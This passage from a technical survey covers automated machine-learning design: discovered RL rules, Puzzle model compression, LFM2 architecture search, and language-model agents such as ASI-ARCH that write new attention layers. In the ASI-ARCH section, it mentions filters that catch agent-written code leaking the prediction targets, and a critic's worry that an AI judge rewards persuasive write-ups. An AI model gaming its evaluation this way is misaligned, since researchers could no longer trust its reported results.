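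$$\nabla_\eta J \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\eta \theta \;\nabla_\theta J\big]$$

The first factor measures how the meta-network's weights affected the agent's weights, and the second measures how the agent's weights affected its expected reward *J*. Many agents playing different games share one meta-network, so meta-training favors a rule that works in all of them. After meta-training, the meta-network's weights stay fixed, and anyone can use it to train new agents.

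Disco57 learned from 57 Atari games. The summary *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) gives its score on those games as 13.86, higher than that of any published human-designed rule. The figure averages the middle half of the results on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. This score comes from new agents playing the games used to learn the rule, so tests on unseen games are better evidence of whether the rule is general. Disco57 beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. It also reached third place on the leaderboard of a 2021 contest in NetHack, a complex dungeon game, without special rewards or subtasks.

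A second rule, Disco103, was also trained on ProcGen and 30 three-dimensional tasks. It matched Disco57 on Atari and did better on the other reported benchmarks. It reached human level on Crafter, a survival game not used in its training. Discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores. Counting each core as a whole TPU, that is at most about 170 TPU-months, or 4% of the compute used for VeLO.

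Disco103 did less well in a small outside test. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) compared it with DQN, a human-designed method from 2015, on six tasks with five agents each. Disco103 had the higher average on two Atari games, Qbert and Seaquest, though the gap on Seaquest was well within the variation between agents. DQN was ahead on the other four tasks. Unlike those in the *Nature* paper, the agents were small, received the console's memory instead of images, and trained for 4 million steps instead of 200 million, so the test does not contradict the Atari record. It does suggest that Disco103 is a poor default for small agents with little training.

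Gaspard also trained a new meta-network on 16 artificial games generated by random neural networks. Agents trained with it did better than agents trained with an untrained meta-network on all 26 games tested, but worse than DQN on all six human-designed tasks. The meta-network's training was far shorter than DiscoRL's, so either the artificial games or the short training could explain why it fell short of DQN.

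### Reading a program and probing a network

Lion's three formulas show that it stores one number per weight, that its steps all have the same size before weight decay, and that it therefore needs a lower learning rate. Readers can also check the original program to see what people changed, such as the length of the memory. The formulas do not explain why Lion often gives better results than AdamW. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sign function adds noise, which discourages memorisation. Consistent with this explanation, in one experiment the network trained with Lion fit its training images less closely than the one trained with AdamW but classified new images more accurately.

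There is no such shortcut with VeLO's weights, so Metz and colleagues studied VeLO by experiment. They trained the same networks for different lengths of time, from 1,000 to 10,000 steps, and the loss always fell sharply just before the end. They also measured the size of VeLO's updates and found that it had learned to start with small ones and to shrink them again later, a schedule that engineers normally program by hand. These experiments show only how VeLO behaves under the conditions tested. It did well on a model of materials for up to about 150,000 steps, but at 200,000 its results were worse than in shorter runs, and Metz and colleagues learned this only by running it for that long.

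*Paper Notes* reports that DiscoRL's free predictions often spike before large rewards and carry information about how random the agent's later choices will be. Changing the predictions for later moments strongly altered the current targets, which shows that the meta-network had developed a form of bootstrapping. The meaning of each prediction is still unclear.

The experiment also has to separate the rule's effect from everything else that changes. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) used Disco103 to train an agent alongside a partner that was also learning. In a short navigation task, the team's score rose by 1.07 points. When they paired the trained agent with the partner's original, untrained version, the score was 0.12 points lower than before training, so the agent had not become better at working with that partner.

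## Architecture search in released language models: Puzzle and LFM2

Most large language models are Transformers, which researchers at Google designed by hand in 2017. A Transformer is a stack of similar layers, each with an attention part, which lets the model use all the earlier text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Early searches for a better Transformer produced little that held up in later tests. Search has done better at the narrower task of making a language model run faster on particular hardware. NVIDIA and Liquid AI have released models designed this way.

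### Searching for a better Transformer

In 2019 David So, Quoc Le and Chen Liang ran an evolutionary search that started from the original Transformer and used an extended version of NASNet's search space. They called the result the Evolved Transformer. Narang, Chung and colleagues tested it along with dozens of other proposed changes in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They kept the training settings fixed and, with a few exceptions, matched each model to a plain Transformer in number of weights or operations. The table compares the Evolved Transformer with the plain Transformer and with SwiGLU, a small human-designed change in which the feed-forward part computes two sets of values and multiplies them together.

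| | Plain Transformer | Evolved Transformer | Transformer with SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations (trillions) | 11.1 | 9.9 | 11.1 |
| Training steps per second | 3.50 | 3.09 | 3.53 |
| Final loss (lower is better) | 1.838 | 1.863 | 1.789 |
| Language understanding | 71.7 | 73.7 | 76.0 |
| Summarisation | 17.8 | 10.8 | 18.2 |
| Answering questions | 23.0 | 24.1 | 24.3 |
| English–German translation | 26.62 | 26.58 | 27.02 |

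The Evolved Transformer used 11% fewer operations but trained 12% more slowly. EfficientNet had similarly reduced arithmetic without saving time. The Evolved Transformer's results were mixed, while SwiGLU improved every score without reducing speed.

Most of the other changes did not help either. Those that did were usually minor, made the model larger or slower, or came from the same codebase that Narang and colleagues used for the tests. Coding errors could have explained the failures, so they asked the creators of 12 techniques to check the code. Six replied, and all confirmed it was correct.

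*Primer* (2021) describes a second search, which produced two changes that accounted for most of its gains. The more effective one was to square the output of ReLU, a function in the feed-forward part that replaces negative numbers with zero, so −2, 0.5 and 3 become 0, 0.25 and 9. The Primer experiments suggested that this worked better than SwiGLU and related functions. The other change added small convolutions to attention, each spanning three neighbouring positions in the text. Wider convolutions did not help and sometimes made results worse.

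Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated that comparison with larger models. They tested 19 changes to a Transformer that already used SwiGLU, with the same data and training recipe for each. At 1.2 billion weights, squared ReLU raised the average score on 12 benchmarks by 0.5 percentage points. The standard deviation between random seeds was 0.2 points, so the gain would look convincing on its own. But if all 19 changes were useless, there would still be a 62% chance that at least one passed the usual test of significance. After correcting for this, Zhao and colleagues found that only two changes remained significant, and squared ReLU was not one of them. One of those two made training collapse at 3 billion weights. Squared ReLU led by 0.9 points at that size, in a single run. It probably helps a little, which is more than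 the study found for most human proposals.

### How Puzzle redesigns a trained model

*Puzzle* (Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that starts from an already trained model to avoid training each candidate architecture from scratch. The model's layers all share the same design, which makes training simpler, but some contribute much less than others when the model runs. Puzzle searches for layers that can be changed to use fewer computing resources.

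The first step is to build a library of alternative parts. For Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, the library had six versions of each attention part. One was the original, and three had a key-value cache (attention's record of the earlier text) a half, a quarter or an eighth as large. The fifth replaced attention with a single matrix multiplication, and the sixth removed it. There were also nine versions of each feed-forward part, including narrower ones. This gives 6 × 9 = 54 combinations per layer and 54<sup>80</sup>, or about 10<sup>138</sup>, possible models.

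Bercovich and colleagues train each new part to match the output of the part it might replace, given the same inputs. They train attention and feed-forward versions separately because this takes only 11 training jobs per layer (4 attention and 7 feed-forward), while training every combination would take 54. Across 80 layers, that is 880 small jobs instead of 4,320. The jobs can run in parallel, and they used only about a billion tokens of text.

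The second step gives every version a damage score. Puzzle puts one new part into the original model, leaves everything else unchanged, and measures how far the model's predictions move. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_{w} p(w)\,\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

Here *p*(*w*) is the probability the original model gives to *w* as the next token, and *q*(*w*) is the altered model's. If the original gives "blue" 80% and "grey" 20%, and the altered model gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.09. Identical predictions give 0. Puzzle averages the divergence over many positions in a text.

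Puzzle also measures how long each version takes and how much memory it needs on the intended GPU, as MnasNet had measured whole networks on a phone. The last step of the search is to choose one version for every layer:

$$\min_{x} \sum_{i}\sum_{j} s_{ij}\,x_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i}\sum_{j} t_{ij}\,x_{ij} \le T, \quad \sum_{i}\sum_{j} (m_{ij} + b\,c_{ij})\,x_{ij} \le M, \quad \sum_{j} x_{ij} = 1$$

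The variable *x<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 if layer *i* uses version *j* and 0 otherwise, and the last condition allows exactly one version per layer. Each version has a damage score *s<sub>ij</sub>*, a running time *t<sub>ij</sub>* and a weight memory *m<sub>ij</sub>*. Its cache for one request takes *c<sub>ij</sub>* of memory, which is multiplied by *b* when the GPU serves *b* requests at once. *T* and *M* are the limits on running time and memory. This is a mixed-integer program, meaning that some of its variables must be whole numbers. Standard software finds a good solution within seconds because it only adds up numbers that Puzzle has already measured, without running any candidate models.

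The parts of the chosen model have not been trained together, so a final round of training, called distillation, adjusts the whole model to match the original's predictions.

### A three-layer example

Suppose a model has three layers that take 10 milliseconds each. Each layer has a slim version that takes 5 milliseconds, and the model can also skip any layer. The table gives invented damage scores.

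| Version | Time | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 10 ms | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slim | 5 ms | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Skipped | 0 ms | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The aim is to halve the total time to 15 milliseconds. Of the 27 combinations, the best that meets this target keeps layer 1 whole, skips layer 2 and slims layer 3, for a total score of 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08. Slimming all three layers would also take 15 milliseconds, but its total score is worse, at 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.12.

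This total is right only if the damage from one change does not depend on the others. Suppose layers 2 and 3 do similar work and can partly compensate for each other. Skipping layer 2 looks harmless when tested alone because the full layer 3 compensates. If layer 3 is also slimmed, it can't do this, and the true damage from both changes might be 0.20. The program would then have picked a poor design, and the error would not be detectable from its scores.

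NVIDIA's later method, Iterative Puzzle, reduces the problem by making the cuts in stages. In the example, a first round with a limit of 20 milliseconds would skip only layer 2, causing damage of 0.05. After some retraining, Puzzle scores the remaining layers again. With layer 2 gone, slimming layer 3 might add 0.15 and slimming layer 1 only 0.07. The second round would therefore slim layer 1, bringing the total damage to about 0.12.

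### How much the search contributed

The first large model from Puzzle was Nemotron-51B, which NVIDIA made from Llama-3.1-70B. It kept 98.4% of the original's accuracy across a set of benchmarks and generated 1.8 to 2.2 times as many tokens per second per GPU, depending on prompt and answer length. The final training used 45 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for the original. Bercovich and colleagues also tried simpler ways of choosing the parts. The table gives MMLU scores from before the final training. MMLU is a multiple-choice test on which guessing gets about 25%.

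| How the parts were chosen | MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Original model, no changes | 81.7 |
| Integer program, full library | 78.4 |
| Integer program, keep or skip only | 75.4 |
| One layer at a time, with the same scores | 70.7 |
| Most weights within the limits | 23.1 |

All four altered models ran at about the same speed. The layer-by-layer method first gave every layer an equal share of the time and memory, then passed on whatever a layer did not use. Although it could choose from the full library of replacements, it did worse than an integer program that could only keep or skip parts, so deciding where to cut mattered more than having many kinds of replacement.

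Directed search made more difference here than in the DARTS search space, where random choice did nearly as well. After 10 billion tokens of retraining, a model assembled at random from Puzzle's library reached 86.6% of the original model's accuracy, while Puzzle's model reached 98.6%. The best of many random models would be a stronger baseline than this single one, but with 80 layers, a random choice is very unlikely to leave every essential layer intact.

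The integer program can only be as good as the damage scores. In *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration*, Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues (2026) found a weakness in these scores when compressing OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. To limit the size of the cache, they wanted to restrict some attention layers to the last 8,192 tokens. Most next-token predictions depend mainly on nearby text, so the usual scores barely change when a layer loses access to distant text. They instead scored these restrictions by accuracy on a benchmark of questions about long documents.

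Puzzle then limited 8 of the 18 attention layers that had covered the whole text to a shorter span, and removed a quarter of the model's experts, which are small, specialised feed-forward networks. On a server with eight H100 GPUs, the new model generated 1.63 times as many tokens per second with long texts and 1.22 times as many with short ones. At the highest reasoning setting, its average accuracy was slightly above the original's. But its score on a long-document benchmark fell from 46.8% to 40.8%, even though the search had used that benchmark. The new model also wrote longer answers, by 9% at the highest reasoning setting and 57% at the middle one. Efficiency measured in finished answers instead of tokens therefore rose at most 1.29-fold.

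### Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B

Bercovich, Abramovich and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B*, applied the staged method to NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super. That model has 40 layers of experts, 40 Mamba layers, which replace attention with a memory of fixed size, and 8 attention layers. In each expert layer, a router sends every token to 22 experts. Puzzle could lower this number and make the experts narrower, by different amounts in different layers. The researchers themselves decided to leave attention unchanged, because its cache was already small. They also decided to cut the memory of every Mamba layer by the same amount, a quarter, because the software that runs the model could not handle different sizes.

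| | Nemotron-3-Super | Puzzle version |
|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 120.7 billion | 75.3 billion |
| Weights used per token | 12.8 billion | 9.3 billion |
| Experts used per token in each layer | 22 | 4 to 18, average 11 |
| Width of each expert | 2,688 | 1,280 to 2,688 |
| Size of Mamba memory | 128 | 96 |

The cuts varied widely between layers. Some layers kept less than a tenth of their original expert capacity per token, while the least affected kept 62%. The compression took three rounds, with 24, 43.2 and 52.8 billion tokens of distillation, or 120 billion in total. The researchers then distilled the model further on texts of up to 512,000 tokens and used reinforcement learning to restore its programming skills, although the reinforcement learning had little effect.

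The model averaged 69.05 over ten benchmarks when Puzzle made the cuts in three rounds, compared with 68.48 when it made them all at once. With three rounds, seven scores were higher, two were lower and one was the same. The layers evidently interact, but not enough to ruin the one-step result.

The finished model scored one to three points lower than the original on most benchmarks. At the same numerical precision, it scored 82.4 on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, down from 83.8, and 56.9 on the programming test SWE-Bench, down from 59.5. One of the larger losses was on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended chat, from 72.8 to 68.6. It matched the original on one long-document benchmark.

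Bercovich and colleagues measured speed on a server with eight B200 GPUs, with each user receiving 100 tokens per second. For prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 64,000, the compressed model raised the server's total output from 20,939 to 42,601 tokens per second, a 2.03-fold gain. For prompts of 50,000 tokens and answers of 2,000, the gain was 1.60-fold. When both models used multi-token prediction, which drafts several tokens at once and then checks them, the gain in the long-answer test fell to about 1.5-fold. The memory savings helped more with extremely long text. A single H100 GPU could handle one request of a million tokens with the original model and eight with the compressed one, because the weights took up about 44.5 gigabytes instead of 70.

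These figures show that the whole procedure works, but they do not separate the effect of the search from that of the retraining. A fair test would shrink every layer by the same amount and then distil the result for just as long. An earlier result suggests that a uniform design can sometimes be enough. According to the original Puzzle paper, NVIDIA used a restricted version of the method, with the same design throughout the model, to reduce Nemotron-H from 56 to 47 billion weights. The smaller model kept 99.94% of the larger one's accuracy on four benchmarks. But that cut was much milder, and uneven layers may matter more when a model loses over a third of its weights.

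### LFM2: testing on phones and laptops

Puzzle can only modify an existing model. Liquid AI wanted new models for phones and laptops, so it searched for an architecture and trained the models from scratch. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) explains that the company had first built an evolutionary search called STAR, which judged quality by how well a model predicted text and efficiency by the size of its cache. Neither measure reliably predicted the company's actual goals of good performance on practical tasks and low running time and memory use on a device.

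Experiments by Zhao and colleagues show that loss on held-out text can be a misleading proxy. One of their altered Transformers replaced the usual attention formula with a simpler one, sigmoid attention. Its loss was only 2.4% higher than the baseline's, so a search guided by loss alone could easily have kept it, but its average score on the 12 benchmarks was 16 points lower.

For LFM2, Liquid AI trained each candidate on the same reference data and scored it on more than 50 internal tests, including mathematics, following instructions and using tools. It also used the software it planned to ship to run every candidate on a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra phone and a laptop processor. The search discarded candidates that were too slow or used too much memory, and ranked the rest by how much they improved the available trade-offs between quality, speed and memory. According to Liquid AI, changing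 what the search measured had a much larger effect than the choice of search space or strategy.

Liquid AI's search covered ordinary attention, attention limited to nearby text, several kinds of linear attention, Mamba and related layers, and short convolutions. It included short convolutions on their own because many of the more elaborate layers already contain one. At every model size, the search produced a design with mostly short convolutions and a few attention layers. The LFM2 model with 1.2 billion weights has 10 convolution layers and 6 attention layers, and the one with 2.6 billion has 22 and 8.

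A convolution layer in LFM2 computes

$$(B,\, C,\, \tilde{h}) = \text{Linear}(h), \qquad o = \text{Linear}_{\text{out}}\big(C \odot \text{Conv}_3(B \odot \tilde{h})\big)$$

where *h* is the input and ⊙ means multiplying number by number. The first step turns the input into three sets of values. *B* controls how much of *h̃* enters the convolution, which blends each position with its two predecessors, and *C* controls how much of the result comes out. The layer needs to remember only the last two positions, so its memory does not grow with the text. The attention layers retrieve information from further back. Primer's search had also settled on convolutions three positions wide, but it added them to attention, while LFM2 uses them in place of most of it.

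Adding linear attention, Mamba-style layers or more convolutions did not improve LFM2's overall quality within the same limits, and usually made it slower or increased its memory use. This is useful evidence against more elaborate designs on small devices, but outsiders cannot judge how close the alternatives came, because Liquid AI did not report the number of candidates, the scores of those it rejected, or a random-search baseline. The result may also be specific to small models that serve one user at a time on an ordinary processor. Nemotron-3-Super, which runs on NVIDIA's servers, relies heavily on Mamba layers.

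Liquid AI later compared the finished models with others on a newer phone, the Galaxy S25. The table gives speeds in tokens per second, first for reading a prompt and then for writing the answer.

| Model | Reading 1,000 tokens | Reading 4,000 tokens | Writing after 1,000 | Writing after 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-1.2B | 335 | 222 | 69.8 | 55.5 |
| Gemma-3-1B (Google) | 377 | 295 | 67.5 | 67.1 |
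| Llama-3.2-1B (Meta) | 229 | 130 | 54.6 | 37.8 |
| Granite-4.0-H-1B (IBM) | 186 | 159 | 46.1 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (Alibaba) | 140 | 98 | 39.7 | 26.9 |

LFM2 was clearly faster than most of its rivals, but Gemma-3-1B processed prompts faster and generated text faster after a long prompt. On the laptop, Gemma was faster in all four tests and processed a 4,000-token prompt 1.65 times as fast as LFM2. Gemma models combine full attention with attention limited to nearby text, and LFM2's search space contained both. Gemma's speed does not prove that the search missed a better design, because Liquid AI was also selecting for quality and memory use. Comparing the quality of the released models cannot show whether it did, because the companies trained them on different data.

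### Human-made parts, fitted to a machine

Both companies used search to arrange parts that people had already invented, not to create new kinds of layer, as some AI agents now do by writing code. Search helped because it could account for a particular machine and workload. According to Bercovich and colleagues, when a device has little memory and serves one request at a time, Puzzle mainly narrows the feed-forward parts, because the cache is small compared with the weights and shrinking it would gain little. When a server handles many long texts at once, the cache can take up more memory than the weights, so cutting attention becomes worthwhile.

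Such a fitted model can also be better than a smaller general-purpose one. NVIDIA used Puzzle to adapt Llama-3.1-8B to the RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. The result was estimated to run about as fast as Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, at 5,856 tokens per second against 5,737. On a scale that combines MMLU with a test of conversation, it scored 74.0, compared with 70.4 for Llama-3.2-3B and 76.4 for the original 8B model.

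## AI agents that invent attention layers: ASI-ARCH, AIRA and CFDN

Since 2025, several research groups have let language-model agents write code for new layers rather than only rearrange existing ones. The agents train small models with these layers and use the results to choose what to try next. Much of this work is on linear attention, which needs less computation than ordinary attention to process long text but recalls details from it less reliably. The agents have produced layers that beat good human designs in small models, though often by margins that chance could partly explain.

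### A memory of fixed size

Ordinary attention stores a key and a value for every earlier token. The key is a list of numbers that works as a label, and the value holds the content. To predict the next token, the model forms a query, compares it with every stored key and blends the values whose keys match best. Doubling the text therefore doubles what the model must store and search at each step.

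Linear attention adds all the pairs into a single matrix *S* instead:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t^{\top} q_t$$

Here *k<sub>t</sub>*, *v<sub>t</sub>* and *q<sub>t</sub>* are the key, value and query at token *t*, and *o<sub>t</sub>* is what the model reads from memory. The matrix stays the same size however long the text is. A typical one has 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers.

Simple addition never removes anything, so outdated and current information pile up. DeltaNet, which Imanol Schlag and colleagues proposed in 2021, first reads what the memory already holds under the new key and then stores only the difference:

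$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, k_t \big(v_t - S_{t-1}^{\top} k_t\big)^{\top}$$

This is the delta rule, where *β<sub>t</sub>*, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error is corrected. Suppose *β* is 1, each key has two numbers and each value is a single number, so the memory is just two numbers. A text mentions that shelf A holds 5 boxes, then that it holds 8, and then that shelf B holds 3. The keys are (1, 0) for A and (0.6, 0.8) for B.

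| | Simple addition | Delta rule |
|---|---|---|
| Memory after "A holds 5" | (5, 0) | (5, 0) |
| Memory after "A holds 8" | (13, 0) | (8, 0) |
| Memory after "B holds 3" | (14.8, 2.4) | (6.92, −1.44) |
| Reading A (correct answer 8) | 14.8 | 6.92 |
| Reading B (correct answer 3) | 10.8 | 3 |

At the second step, simple addition adds the full 8 to the stored 5, while the delta rule adds only the missing 3. At the third, B's key overlaps with A's, so the memory already predicts 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 for B. The delta rule subtracts the excess, which corrects B's value but lowers A's from 8 to 6.92.

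Later human designs are meant to limit this kind of damage. Gated DeltaNet (GDN) lets old content fade, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) lets different parts of the memory fade at different rates, and Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2) has separate controls for erasing and writing.

### How ASI-ARCH runs its experiments

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents ASI-ARCH, a system that starts from DeltaNet and tries to improve it. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, a language model wrote a list of parts and a conventional search combined them. ASI-ARCH's agents instead work without a preset list and can rewrite the layer's code freely, as long as the computation does not grow with the square of the text's length.

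A "researcher" agent modifies one of the ten best designs so far, drawing ideas from four others ranked 11th to 50th. It writes its reasoning and the code in one pass, because a separate programmer working from a description might build something different. Other language models then check that the idea does not repeat an earlier one and that the code does not give the new network access to the tokens it is supposed to predict.

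An "engineer" trains the model, and a debugging agent corrects the code when a run crashes. The system stops runs that are more than twice as slow as DeltaNet. It also discards any design whose training loss is over 10% lower than DeltaNet's, since such a large improvement probably means the answers have leaked. An "analyser" then compares the result with those of closely related designs and writes its conclusions into a shared record. The system searches about 150 notes on human research papers for the three most relevant to the weaknesses the analyser identified, and uses them in later rounds.

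The fitness metric that ranks the designs is

$$\text{Fitness} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}}) + \sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}}) + J\big]$$

The two Δs are improvements over DeltaNet in training loss and benchmark scores. The function *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>) flattens large values, so inputs of 1, 2 and 3 give 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95. *J* is a language model's rating of the design's novelty, efficiency and elegance. The model grades the design from 1 to 10, with DeltaNet fixed at 5 and Gated DeltaNet at 10, and the system rescales the grade to between 0 and 1.

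The judge's opinion counted for more as the search went on. After about 900 designs, better measurements barely raised the score because of the flattening, while the judge's grades kept rising. Xu and colleagues intended this, to encourage variety. *A Breif Look Into An Automated Architecture*, a critical forum post, objects that such a judge may reward persuasive writing.

### From 1,773 trials to five finalists

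The search trained 1,773 designs with 20 million weights each, on a billion tokens of text. Of these, 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the other filters. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 of them with 340 million weights and declared 105 state of the art. They then trained five with 1.3 billion weights on 15 billion tokens. The whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

The first test was easy, since three quarters of the designs passed it, and its benchmark scores were noisy. With 500 questions per benchmark, chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, and the average of seven benchmarks a standard deviation of about 0.8. The training loss is less noisy, and all the eventual winners had a lower loss than Gated DeltaNet. But the benchmark ranking changed a great deal with model size. The winner with the highest average at 20 million weights finished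 in the lower half of the 105 at 340 million, and the best design at 340 million had been unremarkable at 20 million.

"State of the art" here means better than Gated DeltaNet after a short training run of only about three tokens of text per weight. The table gives average percentage accuracy for the more serious test at 1.3 billion weights. The agents had used the eight development benchmarks throughout the search, and the other six were new.

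| | All 14 benchmarks | 8 development benchmarks | 6 new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 51.04 | 55.76 | 44.74 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 50.46 | 55.09 | 44.28 |
| Mamba2 | 51.38 | 56.47 | 44.61 |
| Best ASI-ARCH design | 52.01 | 57.28 | 44.99 |
| Average of the five finalists | 51.60 | 56.53 | 45.03 |

Xu and colleagues emphasise that their best design beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points, nearly three times Mamba2's lead of 0.34. The average lead of the five designs, 0.56 points, is a fairer estimate because it does not single out the luckiest design. The average lead was 0.29 points on the new benchmarks and 0.77 on the development ones. This suggests that some of the improvement was real and some was overfitting, although Xu and colleagues take it as confirmation that the search had not overfitted its benchmarks.

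A single benchmark can produce differences of this size. Gated DeltaNet finished below DeltaNet, even though it had top marks on the judge's scale. Most of the gap came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which Gated DeltaNet scored 54.0% and DeltaNet 60.6%. That difference alone moved the overall average by 0.47 points, about half of the winner's lead. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu of Meta warns that noise often dominates comparisons between architectures, even when the models have 1.3 billion weights and are trained on 100 billion tokens. ASI-ARCH's finalists were trained on less than a sixth as much text.

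The new designs also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet, processed prompts 41% to 48% more slowly and used 42% to 99% more memory. Every model in the comparison was trained on the same amount of text. With equal training time instead, DeltaNet could have learned from at least a fifth more text, and it is not known how much of the 0.97-point lead would have remained.

### The "AlphaGo moment"

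The first version of the ASI-ARCH paper, in July 2025, was titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. It presented the system as the first demonstration of artificial superintelligence for AI research and compared its designs to Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that astonished professional players. It also announced a scaling law for scientific discovery. Online critics suspected that the winning designs had been lucky. The revised version drops the title and most of these claims, counts 105 winning designs instead of 106, and describes the scaling law only as a nearly straight line on a graph.

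The line plots the number of state-of-the-art designs against the number of experiments. One would expect a straight line if each experiment had the same chance of passing a fixed threshold. It means that more computation produces more designs above the threshold, but it does not show whether the designs keep getting better.

Xu and colleagues also had a language model trace the origin of each idea. Among the 105 winners, it attributed 48.6% of the ideas to the notes on human papers and 44.8% to ASI-ARCH's own experiments, and classed 6.6% as original. Original ideas were more common among the other designs, at 10.4%. The winners mostly recombined gates and short convolutions, which is competent engineering but far less original than AlphaGo's Move 37. The best one, FusionGatedFIRNet, sends information along several paths and gives each path its own gate. Earlier designs made the paths share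 a fixed total, so strengthening one weakened the others.

The evidence that the search procedure works is better. In two reruns of 120 designs each, the best scores were 2.52 and 2.43 on a scale with a maximum of 3. In another test, ASI-ARCH and OpenEvolve, a general-purpose program that evolves code as Google's AlphaEvolve does, each got 120 attempts with the same language model. ASI-ARCH produced a valid design in 37% of its attempts and OpenEvolve in 8%. ASI-ARCH's lowest loss was 6.4% below DeltaNet's, and OpenEvolve's was 0.9% below. Another useful baseline would be 120 proposals from the same language model without any record of earlier results.

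Xu and colleagues also had the system summarise its discoveries as design rules and apply them to three other kinds of layer. Average accuracy rose by 0.35 points for Mamba2, 0.14 for HGRN2 and 2.05 for GLA. GLA had been the weakest of the three, and its improved version still scored slightly below the original Mamba2.

### AIRA: arranging layers and inventing them

In *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, Pepe, Lin and colleagues at Meta (2026) gave agents two separate jobs. In one, AIRA-Compose, 11 agents had 24 hours to arrange known layers into a complete network. The agents tested candidates with a few million weights, and the best arrangements served as patterns for models with 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights. This produced 14 architectures, some Transformers and others hybrids of Transformer and Mamba layers.

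With a billion weights, these models consistently beat the company's hand-designed Llama 3.2. One of the Transformers improved accuracy by 2.4% and one of the hybrids by 3.8%. Llama 3.2 was fairly easy to beat, because *Composer*, an earlier search that also tested small models and enlarged the winners, had already produced models that did so. The AIRA models also beat Composer's, which is stronger evidence that the agents contributed something. Pepe and colleagues estimate that one of their Transformers improves 54% faster with scale than Llama 3.2. They based that estimate on small models, and the trend may not continue in much larger ones.

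In AIRA-Design, 20 agents wrote new attention mechanisms, which Pepe and colleagues tested on Long Range Arena, a set of tasks with very long inputs. The agents' designs fell short of the best human results, but came within 2.3% on matching documents and 2.6% on classifying text. This comparison was stricter than the one with Llama 3.2 because it was against the best known method for each task.

The agents beat the best published score on a benchmark based on autoresearch, a program that Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. The task is to train the best small language model within a fixed time. The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.968. It could change the whole training script, so the score does not show how much of the improvement came from the architecture.

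### CFDN: sixteen agents with different backgrounds

Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, started from GDN2, a newer and stronger design than DeltaNet. They used 16 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. To keep the agents from all having the same ideas, the researchers gave each one a text of about 2,000 words on a different field, such as Bayesian filtering, compression of data streams, or the stability of dynamical systems. Each agent kept private notes, and all of them could read a shared record of proposals and results.

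The team had 80 rounds, each devoted to one agent's proposal. One reviewer checked the mathematics and another the novelty, without knowing whose idea it was. The agent revised the proposal, a separate agent wrote the code, and the system trained the new model if it was less than 20% slower than GDN2. After the first 16 rounds, in which everyone had a turn, the system picked the agent with the highest value of

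$$A_i = \bar{r}_i + 0.25\sqrt{\frac{\ln\left(\sum_k N_k\right)}{N_i}}$$

*N<sub>i</sub>* is the number of rounds agent *i* has completed, with older rounds counting for less, and *r̄<sub>i</sub>* is its average reward. An agent earns a reward only if its design beats the best one known when the round began. Suppose the counts add up to 30. An agent with four rounds and an average reward of 0.05 scores 0.05 + 0.23 = 0.28. Another with one round and no reward scores 0.46, so it gets the next turn. This formula, known as an upper confidence bound, favors successful agents while still giving turns to those that have had few.

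The rewards depended on a score that combined loss *L*, common-sense accuracy *Q* and retrieval accuracy *R*, with GDN2's results marked by a zero:

$$U = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{L_0 - L}{s_L} + \frac{Q - Q_0}{s_Q} + \frac{R - R_0}{s_R}\right)$$

The *s* terms are fixed scales that make the three comparable. GDN2 scores 0 by definition, and the older KDA and GDN scored −0.59 and −1.29. The search trained 63 designs with about 150 million weights each. Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN) scored highest, at 1.04. Training all 63 took roughly as much computation as training one model with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens.

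### Correcting the context first

To fit a straight line to data, one needs a slope and an intercept, the part that stays the same whatever the input. GDN2's matrix has no intercept, because everything it returns depends on the query. CFDN adds one in the form of a vector *m*, which contributes the same amount to every reading. When a new token arrives, the two memories predict its value together, and the design corrects the vector before the matrix:

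$$\delta = w \odot v - \big(\bar{S}^{\top} e + c\beta\, m\big), \qquad m \leftarrow m + \frac{c}{\kappa}\,\delta$$

$$\delta' = \left(1 - \frac{c^2\beta}{\kappa}\right)\delta, \qquad S \leftarrow \bar{S} + \frac{1}{\kappa}\, a\, \delta'^{\top}$$

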